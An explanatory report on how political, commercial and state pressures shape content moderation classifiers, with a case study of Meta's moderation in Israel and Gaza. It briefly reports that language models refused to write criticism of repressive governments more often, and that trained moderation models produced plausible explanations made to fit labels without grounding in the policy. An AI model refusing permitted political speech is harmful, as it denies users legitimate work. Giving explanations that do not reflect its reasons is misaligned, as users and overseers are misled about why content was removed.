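# How political ideology, commercial interests and state pressure shape content moderation classifiers

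## How a moderation classifier is made and who decides each step

A content moderation classifier is a model that reads a post and scores how likely it is to break a given rule, such as a ban on threats or hate speech. Online platforms use these scores to decide whether to remove a post, hide it, send it to a human reviewer or leave it alone. The earliest automated tools looked for banned keywords and copies of known images, and users evaded them with small alterations. Machine-learning models trained on labelled examples followed, and large language models, the general-purpose text systems behind chatbots, now do a growing share of the work. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), written from inside the audio company Spotify, traces this history.

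Platforms automate moderation because they have too many posts for people to review. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Meta figures showing that Facebook users made about 60 billion posts a month in mid-2023, when the company had about 15,000 reviewers. That is four million posts a month for each reviewer. One model may therefore screen most of a country's political speech, so people with a stake in that speech have reason to care how the company builds the model. Governments press platforms to take content down, advertisers do not want their brands to appear beside it, and political parties accuse platforms of biasing the rules against them.

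Suppose someone comments "Somebody should burn that ministry down" under a news story about a tax rise. The comment could be a threat, but it is more likely an angry taxpayer's figure of speech. The steps below trace what happens to such a comment and show where political, commercial and state influence can enter. They follow the systems of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, most closely because most of the published detail comes from its staff. Other platforms may differ.

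### The written rule and the labelling policy

In its rule on violence and incitement, Facebook bans language that incites or facilitates serious violence, but acknowledges that people often call for violence in non-serious ways. Policy staff write such rules. The company's own experts are in charge of them, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), and the team has included people with backgrounds in law enforcement and government, according to the Inquirer's *With AI, Facebook can now proactively detect, remove harmful content*. Former officials can bring a state's way of thinking to the team, but their presence alone is not evidence that any state gave instructions.

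Governments can act more directly, by passing a law or sending a removal request, which asks or orders a platform to take down named content. They can also list a group as terrorist. If the platform adopts the listing, the group becomes a designated organisation and praise of it becomes a violation. A comment cheering on the ministry's opponents might then break a rule that it would not have broken the week before. Advertisers influence platforms through money. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), Meta engineers Liu, Lu and colleagues list advertiser trust and regulatory compliance beside user safety among the things that poor moderation undermines. Political conviction matters most where the rule is vague. For example, reasonable policy writers would disagree, perhaps along party lines, about whether arson against an empty government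 building counts as "serious violence".

Smaller platforms often rent a classifier and use the supplier's categories. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) compares suppliers' category lists, which differ considerably. Google's service has labels for politics, religion and belief, and finance, which the services of OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon lack. A politics label makes it easy for a customer to reduce political content, though the label does not remove anything by itself.

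A rule of a few paragraphs cannot settle whether the ministry comment is a violation. Annotators, the people or stand-in models who label the examples a classifier learns from, decide such cases using the labelling policy, a set of written instructions on which examples count as violations. According to Liu and colleagues, policy makers at Meta first label a few hundred representative examples themselves, and these become the standard of truth. They then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Outsiders can read the public rule but seldom the labelling policy. A company could move "burn it down" from the list of figures of speech to the list of threats without changing the public rule.

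### Annotators and the training set

Annotators disagree about hard cases, and the training data reflects their disagreements. It can also reflect old policies. Palla and colleagues point out that companies revise their guidelines but often find it impractical to relabel existing data, so a classifier can go on enforcing a rule the company has dropped. Meta's *Training review teams* describes a tool that highlights slurs and dangerous organisations for reviewers, using lists that vary by region. Whoever maintains these lists therefore gives reviewers a hint before they read the text.

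Engineers choose which labelled posts go into the training set. Hate speech often mentions the groups it attacks, so a model trained on a careless sample learns to treat a group's name as a sign of abuse. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) describes how neutral and even anti-racist posts then receive high toxicity scores. This can happen without anyone intending it. Meta has built a system that steers training towards hate speech its earlier models missed. This should reduce misses, but it could teach the model little about permitted speech that it wrongly removes.

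Commercial interests can also affect the decision to launch a classifier. In the conventional process that Meta describes, engineers run a new model on part of the traffic and measure its effect on user and business metrics. If a classifier caught more threats but drove away commenters, the test would show that loss. The people deciding whether to launch would see these results, though this does not establish that revenue ever decided a launch.

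### The score, the threshold and the exceptions

The threshold is the score at or above which the system acts without asking a person. If the finished classifier gives the ministry comment a score of 0.6, the system acts on it automatically only if the threshold is 0.6 or lower. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022), a study with a Meta co-author, describes two thresholds for Facebook comments under the violence rule. The system hides a comment that scores above the lower threshold, so that readers see it only if they ask for all comments. It deletes a comment that scores above the higher threshold and warns the user who posted it.

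The choice between deleting and hiding a comment can affect later rule-breaking. The study used a dataset of 412 million comments by adult American users in the summer of 2022 to compare comments just above and just below the thresholds for each action. Deletion reduced later rule-breaking in threads of 20 or fewer comments, including by other participants. Hiding had small and statistically insignificant effects.

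Liu and colleagues set the threshold on a validation set, a batch of labelled examples that engineers keep out of training and use for tuning, to meet a target, either for accuracy or for cost. Finding the number is routine once somebody has chosen the target, and the target is a judgement about which mistakes the company would rather make. Managers can change it quickly and for one place only, as Meta did when it temporarily lowered thresholds for content from Israel and Gaza in 2023, a step recorded in the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024). (The Board is a body of outside experts that reviews Meta's moderation decisions.)

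A high score does not always lead to action. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that other automated systems can exempt a Facebook comment that has crossed the threshold. A platform could use such exemptions to protect a newspaper, a head of state or a large advertiser. The sample instruction that Liu and colleagues print for their language model includes the account's stated country and follower count, so a system of this kind has some information about who is posting and from where. They do not say how much weight those fields carry.

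A classifier can also fail to apply an exception in the written policy. Meta's rule on nudity allows uncovered breasts for medical purposes. In one of the Oversight Board's earliest cases, a classifier had removed a Brazilian breast cancer awareness post even though "Breast Cancer" was written in Portuguese at the top of the image. Meta then improved its detection of such text. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send to human reviewers 2,500 pieces of content that the system would previously have removed.

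### Human review and the return of its decisions

Many platforms use a pair of thresholds for review, according to Lykouris and Weng: the system removes what scores above the upper one, leaves up what scores below the lower one, and sends the band between to people. The ministry comment, at 0.6, would probably join that queue. It might wait a long time. Meta ranked its queue in 2022 by a quantity called integrity value, which Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues (2022), in *Bandits for Online Calibration*, define roughly as

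integrity value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity.

Meta assigns a severity number to each type of violation, which means deciding, for example, how many times worse terrorism is than a threat against a building. A government that persuaded Meta to raise one of these numbers would shift reviewers' attention towards that type of violation without changing any rule or threshold. The formula also counts views, which favours viral posts, so an error in a small community may never reach a human reviewer.

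Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* says that each decision a reviewer then makes helps train the technology. But people review only what the model selects, a problem Lykouris and Weng call selective sampling. If the upper threshold is low, the system removes many borderline comments outright, and no reviewer labels the wrongful removals as mistakes unless the commenters appeal. The next version of the classifier then trains on data that contains few corrections of the previous version's errors.

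Automated matching can also spread one reviewer's mistake. Meta keeps banks of images that reviewers have already judged, and its systems act on every match. When a reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia, Meta's systems removed it across the platform. Users made 215 appeals and won 98% of them, but the cartoon stayed in the bank until the Oversight Board took up the case. Although the cartoon criticized state officials, the published facts suggest an error and a failure to follow up, and show no sign of a request from the Colombian government.

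Users can supply some of the missing context when they appeal. In February 2024, Meta received more than seven million appeals against hate speech removals. Eight in ten of the users who appealed chose a new option to explain themselves, and a third of those said that the post was a joke, though the figures don't show how many were right.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

A false positive is a permitted post that the system treats as a violation, and a false negative is a violating post that it misses. cFP is the loss from a false positive, and cFN is the loss from a false negative. We assume that correct decisions cause no loss and that the score p is calibrated, which means that, for example, 30% of posts with a score of 0.3 break the rule.

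Removing a post with score p is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × cFP. Leaving it up is a mistake with probability p, at an expected cost of p × cFN. Removal is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × cFP < p × cFN, which rearranges to p > cFP / (cFP + cFN).

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derived the general form, in which correct decisions may also have costs. A platform that uses threshold t behaves as if cFP / cFN = t / (1 − t). At a threshold of 0.8, a wrongful removal counts 4 times as much as a miss, and at 0.25 it counts one third as much. At 0.95, the certainty that Meta has reportedly required before banning an advertiser for fraud, it counts 19 times as much.

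An example with invented figures shows how much this number matters. A classifier with calibrated scores has scored 70,000 comments: 10,000 with a mean score of 0.9, 20,000 with a mean of 0.6 and 40,000 with a mean of 0.3. The scores in each group are close to its mean. The comments include 9,000 + 12,000 + 12,000 = 33,000 real violations.

| Threshold | Cost of a wrongful removal, relative to a miss | Comments removed | Removed wrongly | Violations caught | Violations missed |
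| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 4 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 24,000 |
| 0.4 | 2/3 | 30,000 | 9,000 | 21,000 | 12,000 |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 70,000 | 37,000 | 33,000 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.4 catches 12,000 more violations and removes 8,000 more permitted comments. Lowering it again to 0.25 catches another 12,000 violations but removes another 28,000 permitted comments, and more than half of all removed comments are then permitted ones. With the same classifier and the same written rule, either 0.8 or 0.25 can be a reasonable choice, depending on how the two kinds of error are weighted. If a wrongful removal counts as 4 and a miss as 1, the weighted total of errors is 28,000 at 0.8 and 148,000 at 0.25, so the high threshold is better. If a miss counts as 3 and a wrongful removal as 1, the totals are 73,000 and 37,000, so the low threshold is better.

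The formula does not specify who is harmed by each error. Removing the ministry comment mostly harms the person who wrote it, while the company pays the fine for leaving up a real threat. A law with heavy fines for missed violations therefore pushes the threshold down and produces over-enforcement, the removal of too much permitted speech. Advertisers who object to content near their ads have the same effect. When the doubtful post is a paid advertisement, removing it loses the company revenue, which encourages under-enforcement, leaving too much violating content up. The ratio implied by a threshold also may not reflect any comparison the company made between the two harms. It might have chosen 0.8 because its reviewers could handle no more appeals.

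### What poor calibration does to the reading

All this depends on calibrated scores, and real scores are often poorly calibrated. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) tested a language model on 142,658 comments without training it for the task. Comments that the model scored at 0.97 for toxicity had an average human rating of 0.49. A platform with its threshold at 0.97 would seem to treat a wrongful removal as 32 times as bad as leaving up a toxic comment. If the human average is correct, the real ratio for comments at that score is about one to one, though the average is an imperfect standard because it partly measures disagreement among the raters. A standard statistical correction cut the average gap between score and human rating from 0.33 to 0.13 on natural traffic.

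Training data can produce the gap when violations are far more common in it than in live traffic. Engineers often build training sets this way because there would otherwise be too few violations to learn from. Elkan gives a formula for correcting scores when the base rate, the share of posts that break the rule, differs between the two. Suppose violations make up half of the training examples but 1% of live comments, and that violating comments are otherwise similar in both, as are permitted ones. In the training set, a raw score of 0.9 means the odds that a comment is a violation are 9 to 1. In live traffic those odds shrink by a factor of 99, to 1 to 11, which is a probability of about 8%. If an engineer skips the correction and sets the threshold at 0.9, the classifier will remove about eleven permitted comments for each violation among comments with that score.

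*On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models* (2022) found that common multilingual models were highly miscalibrated in languages with little training data when they had been given no labelled examples in those languages. Suppose a platform removes posts that score 0.8 or higher in every language, but posts at that score break the rule 80% of the time in one language and 50% of the time in another. The company can truthfully say it applies one standard worldwide, yet it treats a wrongful removal as four times as bad as a miss for speakers of the first language and as equally bad for speakers of the second. In languages where scores run too low, the same threshold leaves real threats up.

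The same work improved calibration substantially across languages, so the gap depends at least partly on effort and money. Market size and government pressure can both influence which languages get that effort. Meta says its newer systems work in the languages of 98% of people online, but that figure doesn't measure whether a score of 0.8 means the same thing in Amharic as in English.

### Language-model moderators

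A language-model moderator is a large language model that applies a written policy to posts, in place of a classifier trained for one rule. By June 2026, AI did half of Meta's content review, according to the company's own figure, cited in Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. In the simplest setup, the platform puts an instruction, the policy text and the post into one prompt and asks for a verdict. Staff can then change a rule by editing a sentence, without new labels or retraining.

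This shortens the pipeline and shifts power to whoever writes the prompt, who now does much of what annotators did. Palla and colleagues observe that this person is often a machine-learning engineer without training in policy. They tested different wordings of one policy on 2,115 requests to a music service, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. A version with altered punctuation and a more concise version reached almost identical accuracy, 78.90% and 78.97%, but gave different verdicts on some of the same texts. Only the affected users would notice such a change, because it barely alters overall accuracy. The finding comes from a small model tested on short playlist requests, but *Case as Judge* (2026) still treats sensitivity to wording as an obstacle to consistent enforcement.

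The model also has leanings from pretraining, when it learns from a vast body of text before anyone gives it a moderation policy, and from its maker's later adjustments. If the prompt does not specify whether "burn that ministry down" is a threat, the model's answer depends on this earlier training, in which the platform may have had no say. Panellists at an internet governance session, summarised in Digital Watch's *WS #219 Generative AI Llms in Content Moderation Rights Risks* (2025), warned that a handful of companies build the models that smaller platforms use. Even Meta relied on Google's Gemini before it moved to its own model, RedUSERS reported in *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026). A supplier's instructions can also outrank the customer's. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) explains that a model ought to follow a platform's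 moderation prompt only where the prompt agrees with earlier layers of instruction.

There is some evidence that state pressure reaches the models by this route. The Oversight Board asked popular models for political criticism of various governments, and they refused more than twice as often when the government was repressive, according to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta's Oversight Board says* (2026). However, a model could refuse to write criticism without removing criticism that other people wrote.

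Companies can train a language model further on their own cases with relatively few labels. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and found that a few hundred examples often matched conventional training on tens of thousands. On one task, 61 examples did as well as the full set of 677. Those 61 were borderline cases, on which the untrained model gave conflicting answers when asked repeatedly. Whoever labels a few dozen borderline posts may set the line for millions of others, so that small group's political views would matter more than those of any single annotator in the older pipeline.

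The scores of these trained models clustered near 0 and 1, so moving the threshold from 0.8 to 0.4 might change very little. Having the model reconsider its first answer helped. On one task, with the threshold set so that 90% of removals were right, the share of violations caught rose from 5% to 59%. During training, the models also produced plausible explanations that were made to fit the expected label and had no firm basis in the policy, so a user who receives such an explanation may not learn why the comment was removed.

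Different models make different kinds of errors. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B flagged far too much harmless text, while OLMo-2-7B had the best overall calibration but missed harmful text at the highest rate. Both models are small by current standards. A platform choosing between them would be choosing between over-enforcement and under-enforcement before writing any policy.

### Three meanings of bias

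People who call a moderation system biased may mean that it removes more posts from one group than from another, that it makes more mistakes about one group, or that somebody meant it to favour a side. Each claim needs different evidence. Another invented example shows how they differ. Supporters of party X and party Y each post 10,000 comments. A calibrated classifier scores 1,000 comments from X and 3,000 from Y at 0.9, and the rest at 0. The threshold is 0.8 for everyone.

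The removal rates are 10% and 30%. Even a perfect classifier would produce unequal rates if the base rates differed, so removal counts alone cannot show that the system treats Y's supporters worse than their posts warrant.

An error rate depends on the choice of denominator. Of the comments removed from each party's supporters, one in ten was permitted, and the platform can call that equal treatment. But X's supporters posted 9,100 permitted comments and lost 100 of them, or 1.1%, while Y's posted 7,300 and lost 300, or 4.1%. A permitted comment from a supporter of Y is almost four times as likely to be removed. Both calculations are correct. When one party's supporters break the rules more often and the classifier makes mistakes, no platform can equalise both of these rates and the share of prohibited comments it misses, so it has to choose which inequality to accept.

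Classifiers can also miss abuse of some groups more often than others. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) changed only the target's identity in hateful sentences and found that language models under-detected abuse of women. Sending uncertain cases to human reviewers would not close the gap, because the models were no less confident in their errors about women than in their errors about other targets.

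Base rates depend on the labelling policy. If the policy counts a slogan of party Y as a threat, Y's base rate goes up, the classifier learns to flag the slogan, and every later audit that uses the same labels counts the removals as correct. Such an audit can test whether the system follows the policy, but to test the policy itself, someone has to relabel the posts under a different one, preferably with annotators from both parties.

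Error rates are weak evidence that anyone intended a classifier to be biased, because ignorance or a wish to save money can produce the same rates as malice. Better evidence would be a message asking for a lower threshold for one party, an exemption written for a named politician, or a record showing that managers knew of a disparity and kept it because it suited them. Intentional bias can also be absent from the error rates, as when someone writes a neutral-sounding rule that they expect one side to break more often.

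## Israel and the Palestinian territories: a missing Hebrew classifier and lowered thresholds

In the spring of 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families from Sheikh Jarrah, a neighbourhood of East Jerusalem, grew into fighting between Israel and Hamas, the armed Islamist movement that governed Gaza. Hamas fired rockets into Israel, and Israel bombed Gaza, until a ceasefire took hold on 21 May. During the fighting, some civil society groups wrote to Meta to object that it was restricting Palestinian speech, and others wrote to complain that antisemitic posts were on the rise.

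That September, the Oversight Board recommended an independent investigation into whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias, including in its automated systems. Meta commissioned one from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy and business network whose members include large companies. BSR worked on the review until April 2022, and it was published in September 2022.

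### What BSR measured

BSR had better access than most outside researchers get. It interviewed Meta staff and affected people on all sides, examined individual removals and account restrictions, and analysed Meta's records of Arabic and Hebrew cases from Israel and the Palestinian territories. However, it published almost no figures, because the data did not meet its standard for disclosure, and it warned readers not to treat the result as an audit. Meta had also estimated how common violations were across the Arabic-language market but not in any single country, so nobody could say how many posts it should have removed in either language.

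Within these limits, BSR found more over-enforcement per user in Arabic than in Hebrew. Meta also had a significantly higher rate of proactive detection in Arabic, meaning its systems more often flagged a suspect post before any user reported it. BSR attributed the gap in detection largely to Meta's policy on designated organisations, which follows American law and covers Hamas, and to the lack of a Hebrew hostile speech classifier. Meta had such a classifier, a model that looks for hate speech and calls to violence, in Arabic.

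Meta more often failed to act on Hebrew posts that broke its rules. BSR blamed the missing Hebrew classifier and the loss of Hebrew-speaking employees and contractors in the weeks before the fighting. It also found that Meta made mistakes that don't fit this pattern, leaving up incitement against Israelis and praise of Hamas and wrongly removing posts by Israelis.

A missing classifier can greatly distort moderation results. Suppose that Arabic speakers and Hebrew speakers each write 100,000 comments, and that 1,000 in each language break the rules. In Arabic, a classifier catches 700 violations and wrongly removes 300 permitted comments. In Hebrew, the platform has no classifier, so it relies on user reports and removes 200 violations and 20 permitted comments. Arabic speakers lose 15 times as many permitted comments, although both groups broke the rules equally often. Someone who saw only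 the totals, 1,000 removals against 220, might conclude that Arabic speakers broke the rules more often.

Both errors can hurt Palestinians, who lose permitted posts in Arabic and are also the likely targets of the Hebrew incitement that stays up. A Hebrew classifier would help with the incitement, but it would do nothing about the harmless posts that the Arabic model removes. It would also add wrongful removals in Hebrew. Users who want less moderation overall would not consider stricter moderation of Hebrew an improvement.

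### Dialect, a hashtag and other causes

Arabic has many spoken dialects, and BSR thought Meta's classifiers were probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect. It is less common than others, and the training labels came from reviewers who might not understand it. Meta did not reliably send posts to reviewers who spoke the dialect, so a reviewer from another country could misread a Palestinian idiom, and the classifier could then learn the mistake. Hebrew is more standardised and most of its speakers live in Israel, so Hebrew reviewers usually knew both the language and the context. This explanation is plausible, but BSR listed it among possible causes for Meta to investigate and published no error rates by dialect.

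The best-documented error came from a manually edited blocklist, not a classifier. An outsourced Meta worker added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags while copying terms from an updated US Treasury Department sanctions list, which included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed Palestinian group. Palestinians were using the hashtag for the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, one of the holiest sites in Islam, which Israeli police had entered during prayers on 7 May. Meta's search results stopped showing the hashtag during the crisis. Users reported the block on 11 May and Meta explained the error the next day.

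This is a borderline case of political influence. The term came from a government's list, but BSR reported no government request to block the hashtag. BSR blamed a lack of oversight at Meta, which had let a contractor's employee make a change with such large consequences. Meta later required its own specialists to approve such additions.

Several other things reduced the reach of Palestinian posts. The number of cases rose as much as tenfold on peak days, and Meta had too few reviewers in either language. When Meta wrongly removed a post, it could also give the user a strike, which can limit an account's visibility. The strike stayed unless the user appealed. Meta had also deliberately reduced the visibility of repeatedly reshared content in Israel and the Palestinian territories, whatever its politics. On 5 and 6 May, a technical fault stopped Instagram users around the world from resharing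 posts in their stories. A Palestinian activist whose audience suddenly shrank could not have told these causes apart and could reasonably have suspected censorship.

### Unintentional bias

BSR defined intentional bias as deliberately treating some people differently from others, and unintentional bias as the result of policies that look neutral, or exist to comply with the law, but affect some groups differently. BSR found various instances of unintentional bias against Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users. It did not identify any intentional bias, either at Meta as a whole or among individual employees, and found no evidence of racial, ethnic or religious animus in the teams that governed content.

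BSR's finding of unintentional bias is well supported, though the size of the bias is unknown. Meta had no Hebrew classifier, which would produce unequal treatment whatever anyone at the company felt. The evidence on intent is weaker. Meta paid for the review, supplied the data and made its staff available for interview, and employees who had acted from prejudice would be unlikely to admit it. BSR did not say how many internal messages it had read, if any. Its finding counts against the theory that Meta set out to silence Palestinians, but doesn't rule out that some managers knew about the gap between Arabic and Hebrew moderation and were content to leave it.

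Commercial considerations could also explain the gap. About 400 million people speak Arabic and about 10 million speak Hebrew, so an Arabic classifier covers many more users for similar effort. In its response, Meta (2022) noted that accurate classifiers are harder to maintain in less widely spoken languages because training takes large amounts of text. If this is why Hebrew came later, a decision about costs produced a result that looked political to the people it affected.

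### The Hebrew classifier after its launch

By the time BSR's review came out, Meta had launched a Hebrew classifier that detected violating content and acted on it. The company also committed to carrying out 10 of BSR's 21 recommendations in full and four in part. It was experimenting with an Arabic classifier, but this model was meant to identify a post's dialect so that the right reviewer could see it, not to detect hostile speech in Palestinian Arabic.

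According to the Middle East Institute, a Washington research organisation, Meta told the Oversight Board in September 2023 that it had met the goal of a working Hebrew classifier. Weeks later, on 7 October, Hamas attacked Israel, killing about 1,200 people, and Israel went to war in Gaza. The institute writes that Meta then admitted internally that it had not been using the classifier on Instagram comments because it did not have enough data. Both accounts can be true, because a company can have a classifier that works acceptably on Facebook posts and still not trust it on Instagram comments, which are short, full of slang and often depend on the picture above them. But anyone who read that Meta had met the goal would have assumed the classifier was used more widely.

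Meta (2024) reported that it had increased its moderation resources for Hebrew after the attack and improved the routing of Arabic posts. It counted 10 of the recommendations as complete since BSR's review and five as in progress. The update contained no accuracy figures for the Hebrew classifier. A month later, in the joint letter *Israel and Palestine* (2024), the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 and 11 other groups asked for these figures, particularly the classifier's precision (the share of flagged posts that break the rules) and recall (the share of violations that it flags). If recall were low, Meta would have a Hebrew classifier but most Hebrew incitement would stay up.

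Meta may not have known all of these figures itself. The Guardian's *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents* (2024) describes a score called policy precision. To calculate it, human experts recheck decisions by moderators and automated systems and grade how well they match the rules. Meta did this for English, Spanish, Arabic and Thai, among other languages. According to the internal documents, scoring some Hebrew decisions was "unfeasible" because of an "absence of translation". The former employee who supplied the documents said the real obstacle was a lack of reviewers who knew Hebrew, and that checks in Hebrew were ad hoc. Meta replied that it had several systems for measuring accuracy in Hebrew, including evaluation by Hebrew-speaking reviewers.

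Most clearly, this difference meant that Meta knew less reliably what it was missing or wrongly removing in Hebrew, so it could not properly make the comparison with Arabic that the Oversight Board had wanted. The former employee thought the difference could lead to over-enforcement in Arabic, but this does not directly follow, since regular checks on Arabic decisions should help Meta find and correct its mistakes there.

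The documents also contained a rule on boycotts that shows how a political judgement can enter before any classifier runs. Moderators had to remove "boycott Jewish shops" and "boycott Muslim shops" but allow "boycott Arab stores". Meta explained that it banned boycott calls based only on religion and allowed those based on nationality, including "boycott Israeli shops", because these are usually protests against a government. Nadim Nashif, who directs the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh, objected that "Arab" is not a nationality like "Israeli". Arabs come from many countries, he argued, so a boycott of Arab shops targets people rather than a state. In his view, the rule protects Jews as a group and leaves Arabs exposed. Checking accuracy against Meta's rule could not settle this dispute, because the rule itself is what Nashif disputes.

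### October 2023: the threshold for hiding comments

After the 7 October attack, hostile comments on Instagram in the region increased five- to tenfold. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell, 2023), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents and a Meta manager's account, describes how Meta responded. Meta normally hid a comment when its system calculated at least 80% certainty that the comment broke the rules. It cut this threshold to 40% across a swath of the Middle East. The cut was one of a set of temporary measures that Meta had also used in earlier wars and during the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. When hostile comments kept coming from the Palestinian territories, Meta cut the threshold to 25% there alone. Senator Warren's office set out the newspaper's figures in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark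 Zuckerberg, that December.

If the scores were calibrated, lowering the threshold for Palestinians meant that Meta went from treating a wrongly hidden comment as four times as bad as a missed violation to treating it as one third as bad. The last cut affected comments with scores between 25% and 40%. If calibration was perfect, 60% to 75% of these comments broke no rule, so Meta was hiding more permitted comments than hostile ones in this range, which anyone who understood the scores could have predicted.

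Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* reports that a Meta spokesperson defended the decision by saying that more comments from Palestinians broke the rules and that the company lowered the threshold to match the results in other regions. Meta seems to have wanted a similar level of hostile comments to remain visible everywhere. That aim is defensible, particularly from the viewpoint of the people the comments attacked. But where more comments break the rules, reaching the same level requires a lower threshold, which harms users in the same place who have done nothing wrong. Meta had publicly pledged to apply its policies equally around the world, and an employee wrote on an internal forum that the company's words and actions seemed "completely opposed".

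The case for the lower threshold depends partly on how well the model was calibrated for Palestinian Arabic. If it scored comments in that dialect too low because it had seen too few of them in training, then 25% there might have been roughly equivalent to 40% elsewhere, and the lower threshold would have been a crude correction. If it scored them too high, then even more of the newly hidden comments were harmless. BSR had warned a year earlier that the classifiers were probably least reliable for this dialect, which should have made Meta hesitate before lowering the threshold most where Palestinians lived. Senator Warren's office also cited a report that Instagram had hidden comments because they contained the Palestinian flag emoji. A very low threshold would tend to cause this kind of error, although nobody has shown that it did here.

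This decision is harder to call unintentional than anything Meta did in May 2021. BSR defines intentional bias as deliberately treating some people differently, and Meta deliberately set a different standard for one population. Meta said it did so because of the volume of hostile comments, and the reporting contains no evidence of animus or of an order from the Israeli government. BSR's finding on intent, which Meta's defenders tend to cite, covers only May 2021 and so doesn't apply to this decision, which Meta made two years later.

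A lower threshold only affects comments that a classifier has scored. If Meta was not running its Hebrew classifier on Instagram comments, lowering the threshold to 40% may have changed little for hostile comments in Hebrew, unless another model was scoring them. Ynetnews reports that the change worked well in Israel, but does not separate Hebrew comments from Arabic ones.

### October 2023: the thresholds for removing posts

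The Oversight Board learned of another change through two appeals that it decided in December 2023. Meta had lowered the thresholds at which its classifiers removed content under four policies: graphic violence, hate speech, incitement to violence, and bullying and harassment. According to the Board's summary of the two cases, the lower thresholds applied to content from Israel and Gaza in all languages. The Board did not publish the threshold values. The two changes differ in almost every respect, though commentators sometimes conflate them.

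| | Hiding comments | Removing content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known from | Internal documents and a manager, via the Wall Street Journal | Meta's answers to the Oversight Board |
| Rules | Hateful or inflammatory comments | Graphic violence, hate speech, incitement, bullying and harassment |
| Area | Part of the Middle East, then a further cut for the Palestinian territories alone | Israel and Gaza together |
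| Threshold | From 80% to 40%, then 25% | Lowered by an unpublished amount |

Meta told the Board that it had put safety first because violent content was surging and human reviewers could not keep up. It accepted that a lower threshold would remove more permitted posts as well as more violating ones. To soften the effect, it stopped giving users strikes for videos that its systems removed by automatic matching.

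The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision concerns an Instagram video from the second week of November 2023. The video showed the aftermath of a strike on or near Gaza City's Al-Shifa hospital, with dead or injured people, including children, on the ground. The caption blamed the "usurping occupation", meaning the Israeli army. Meta's systems removed the video under a rule against visible internal organs. The user appealed, and an automated system rejected the appeal because the classifier had rated the violation as high-confidence. No person at Meta looked at the post until the Board selected the case. Meta then said it could not tell whether the video showed internal organs, but that even if it did, the post should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user had shared it to raise awareness.

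The Board agreed that a crisis can justify temporary restrictions, but said it does not justify readily removing graphic content that people share to condemn or document possible war crimes. It added that such removals can even deprive people on the ground of information they need for their safety. It considered the suspension of account strikes helpful but insufficient. It also distinguished this video from the footage of early October, when attackers were using social media to broadcast their own atrocities. In November, journalists had little access to Gaza, and residents' videos were an important source of news.

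The Board thought that the lower threshold may have made the error worse. It may not have mattered much in this case, since a post that scored high enough for an automatic rejection on appeal might have crossed the old threshold too. The more basic problem was that Meta's written policy allowed graphic videos with captions condemning the violence to stay up behind a warning screen, but its automated systems did not appear able to apply that exception. The Brazilian breast cancer post had exposed a similar problem. Raising the threshold again would have kept some videos up, but the classifier still would not have taken their captions into account.

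In the other case, the Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*, the removed post was pro-Israeli. A Facebook user had shared a video of a woman begging her Hamas kidnappers not to kill her, with the hashtag #FreeIsrael and a plea to understand what had happened on 7 October. Meta's policy banned footage showing visible victims at the moment of a designated terrorist attack, even when shared to condemn it. The company had added the video to a bank of images for automatic matching, so its systems removed the post without applying a threshold for hate or violence. Meta banned such footage to protect the hostages' dignity and to prevent Hamas supporters from using it to celebrate. The Board accepted these reasons for the first days of the war.

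Hostages' families then began to share such videos to campaign for the hostages' release, and the Israeli government and news organisations shared them to answer people who denied the attacks. Around 20 October, Meta began to allow the footage behind a warning screen, but only from accounts in its cross-check programme, which guarantees extra human review to selected users. It extended the exception to everyone on 16 November and announced it on 5 December. The Board called the exception justified but late. It also objected to the use of cross-check, because Meta had always described the programme as a way to prevent mistakes but had now used it to give selected users a more permissive rule than everyone else.

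Meta wrongly kept down a video of Palestinian suffering and was slow to allow one of Israeli suffering, so the two cases together don't show that it favoured one side. But the errors ended differently. Meta noticed that the hostage rule was blocking families, a government and news organisations, and wrote an exception before the Board intervened. Meta's rules already had an exception that covered the hospital video, but the user needed the Board to get it applied. Meta was responding partly to the Israeli government's use of the hostage footage, but the decision contains no evidence that the government asked for the hostage exception.

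Meta described the lower removal thresholds as temporary but had not restored the old ones by 11 December 2023. PBS's *Meta's oversight board reversed initial decisions to remove 2 videos* quotes Meta's reply to the rulings that it had already reinstated both posts and would take no further action. The Board made no formal recommendations, so Meta had no duty to report back on whether or when it raised the thresholds again.

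### Counting removals from outside

In the same month, Human Rights Watch published the largest collection of individual complaints from the first weeks of the war. It had asked the public, in English, Arabic and Hebrew, for examples of censorship of any viewpoint on Israel and Palestine. Its researchers reviewed 1,285 reports and kept 1,050, excluding those that had too little evidence or might count as incitement. Of these, 1,049 involved peaceful support for Palestine and one involved support for Israel. The cases included deleted posts, suspended accounts and sharp drops in visibility. In more than 300, users could not appeal against a restriction on their account.

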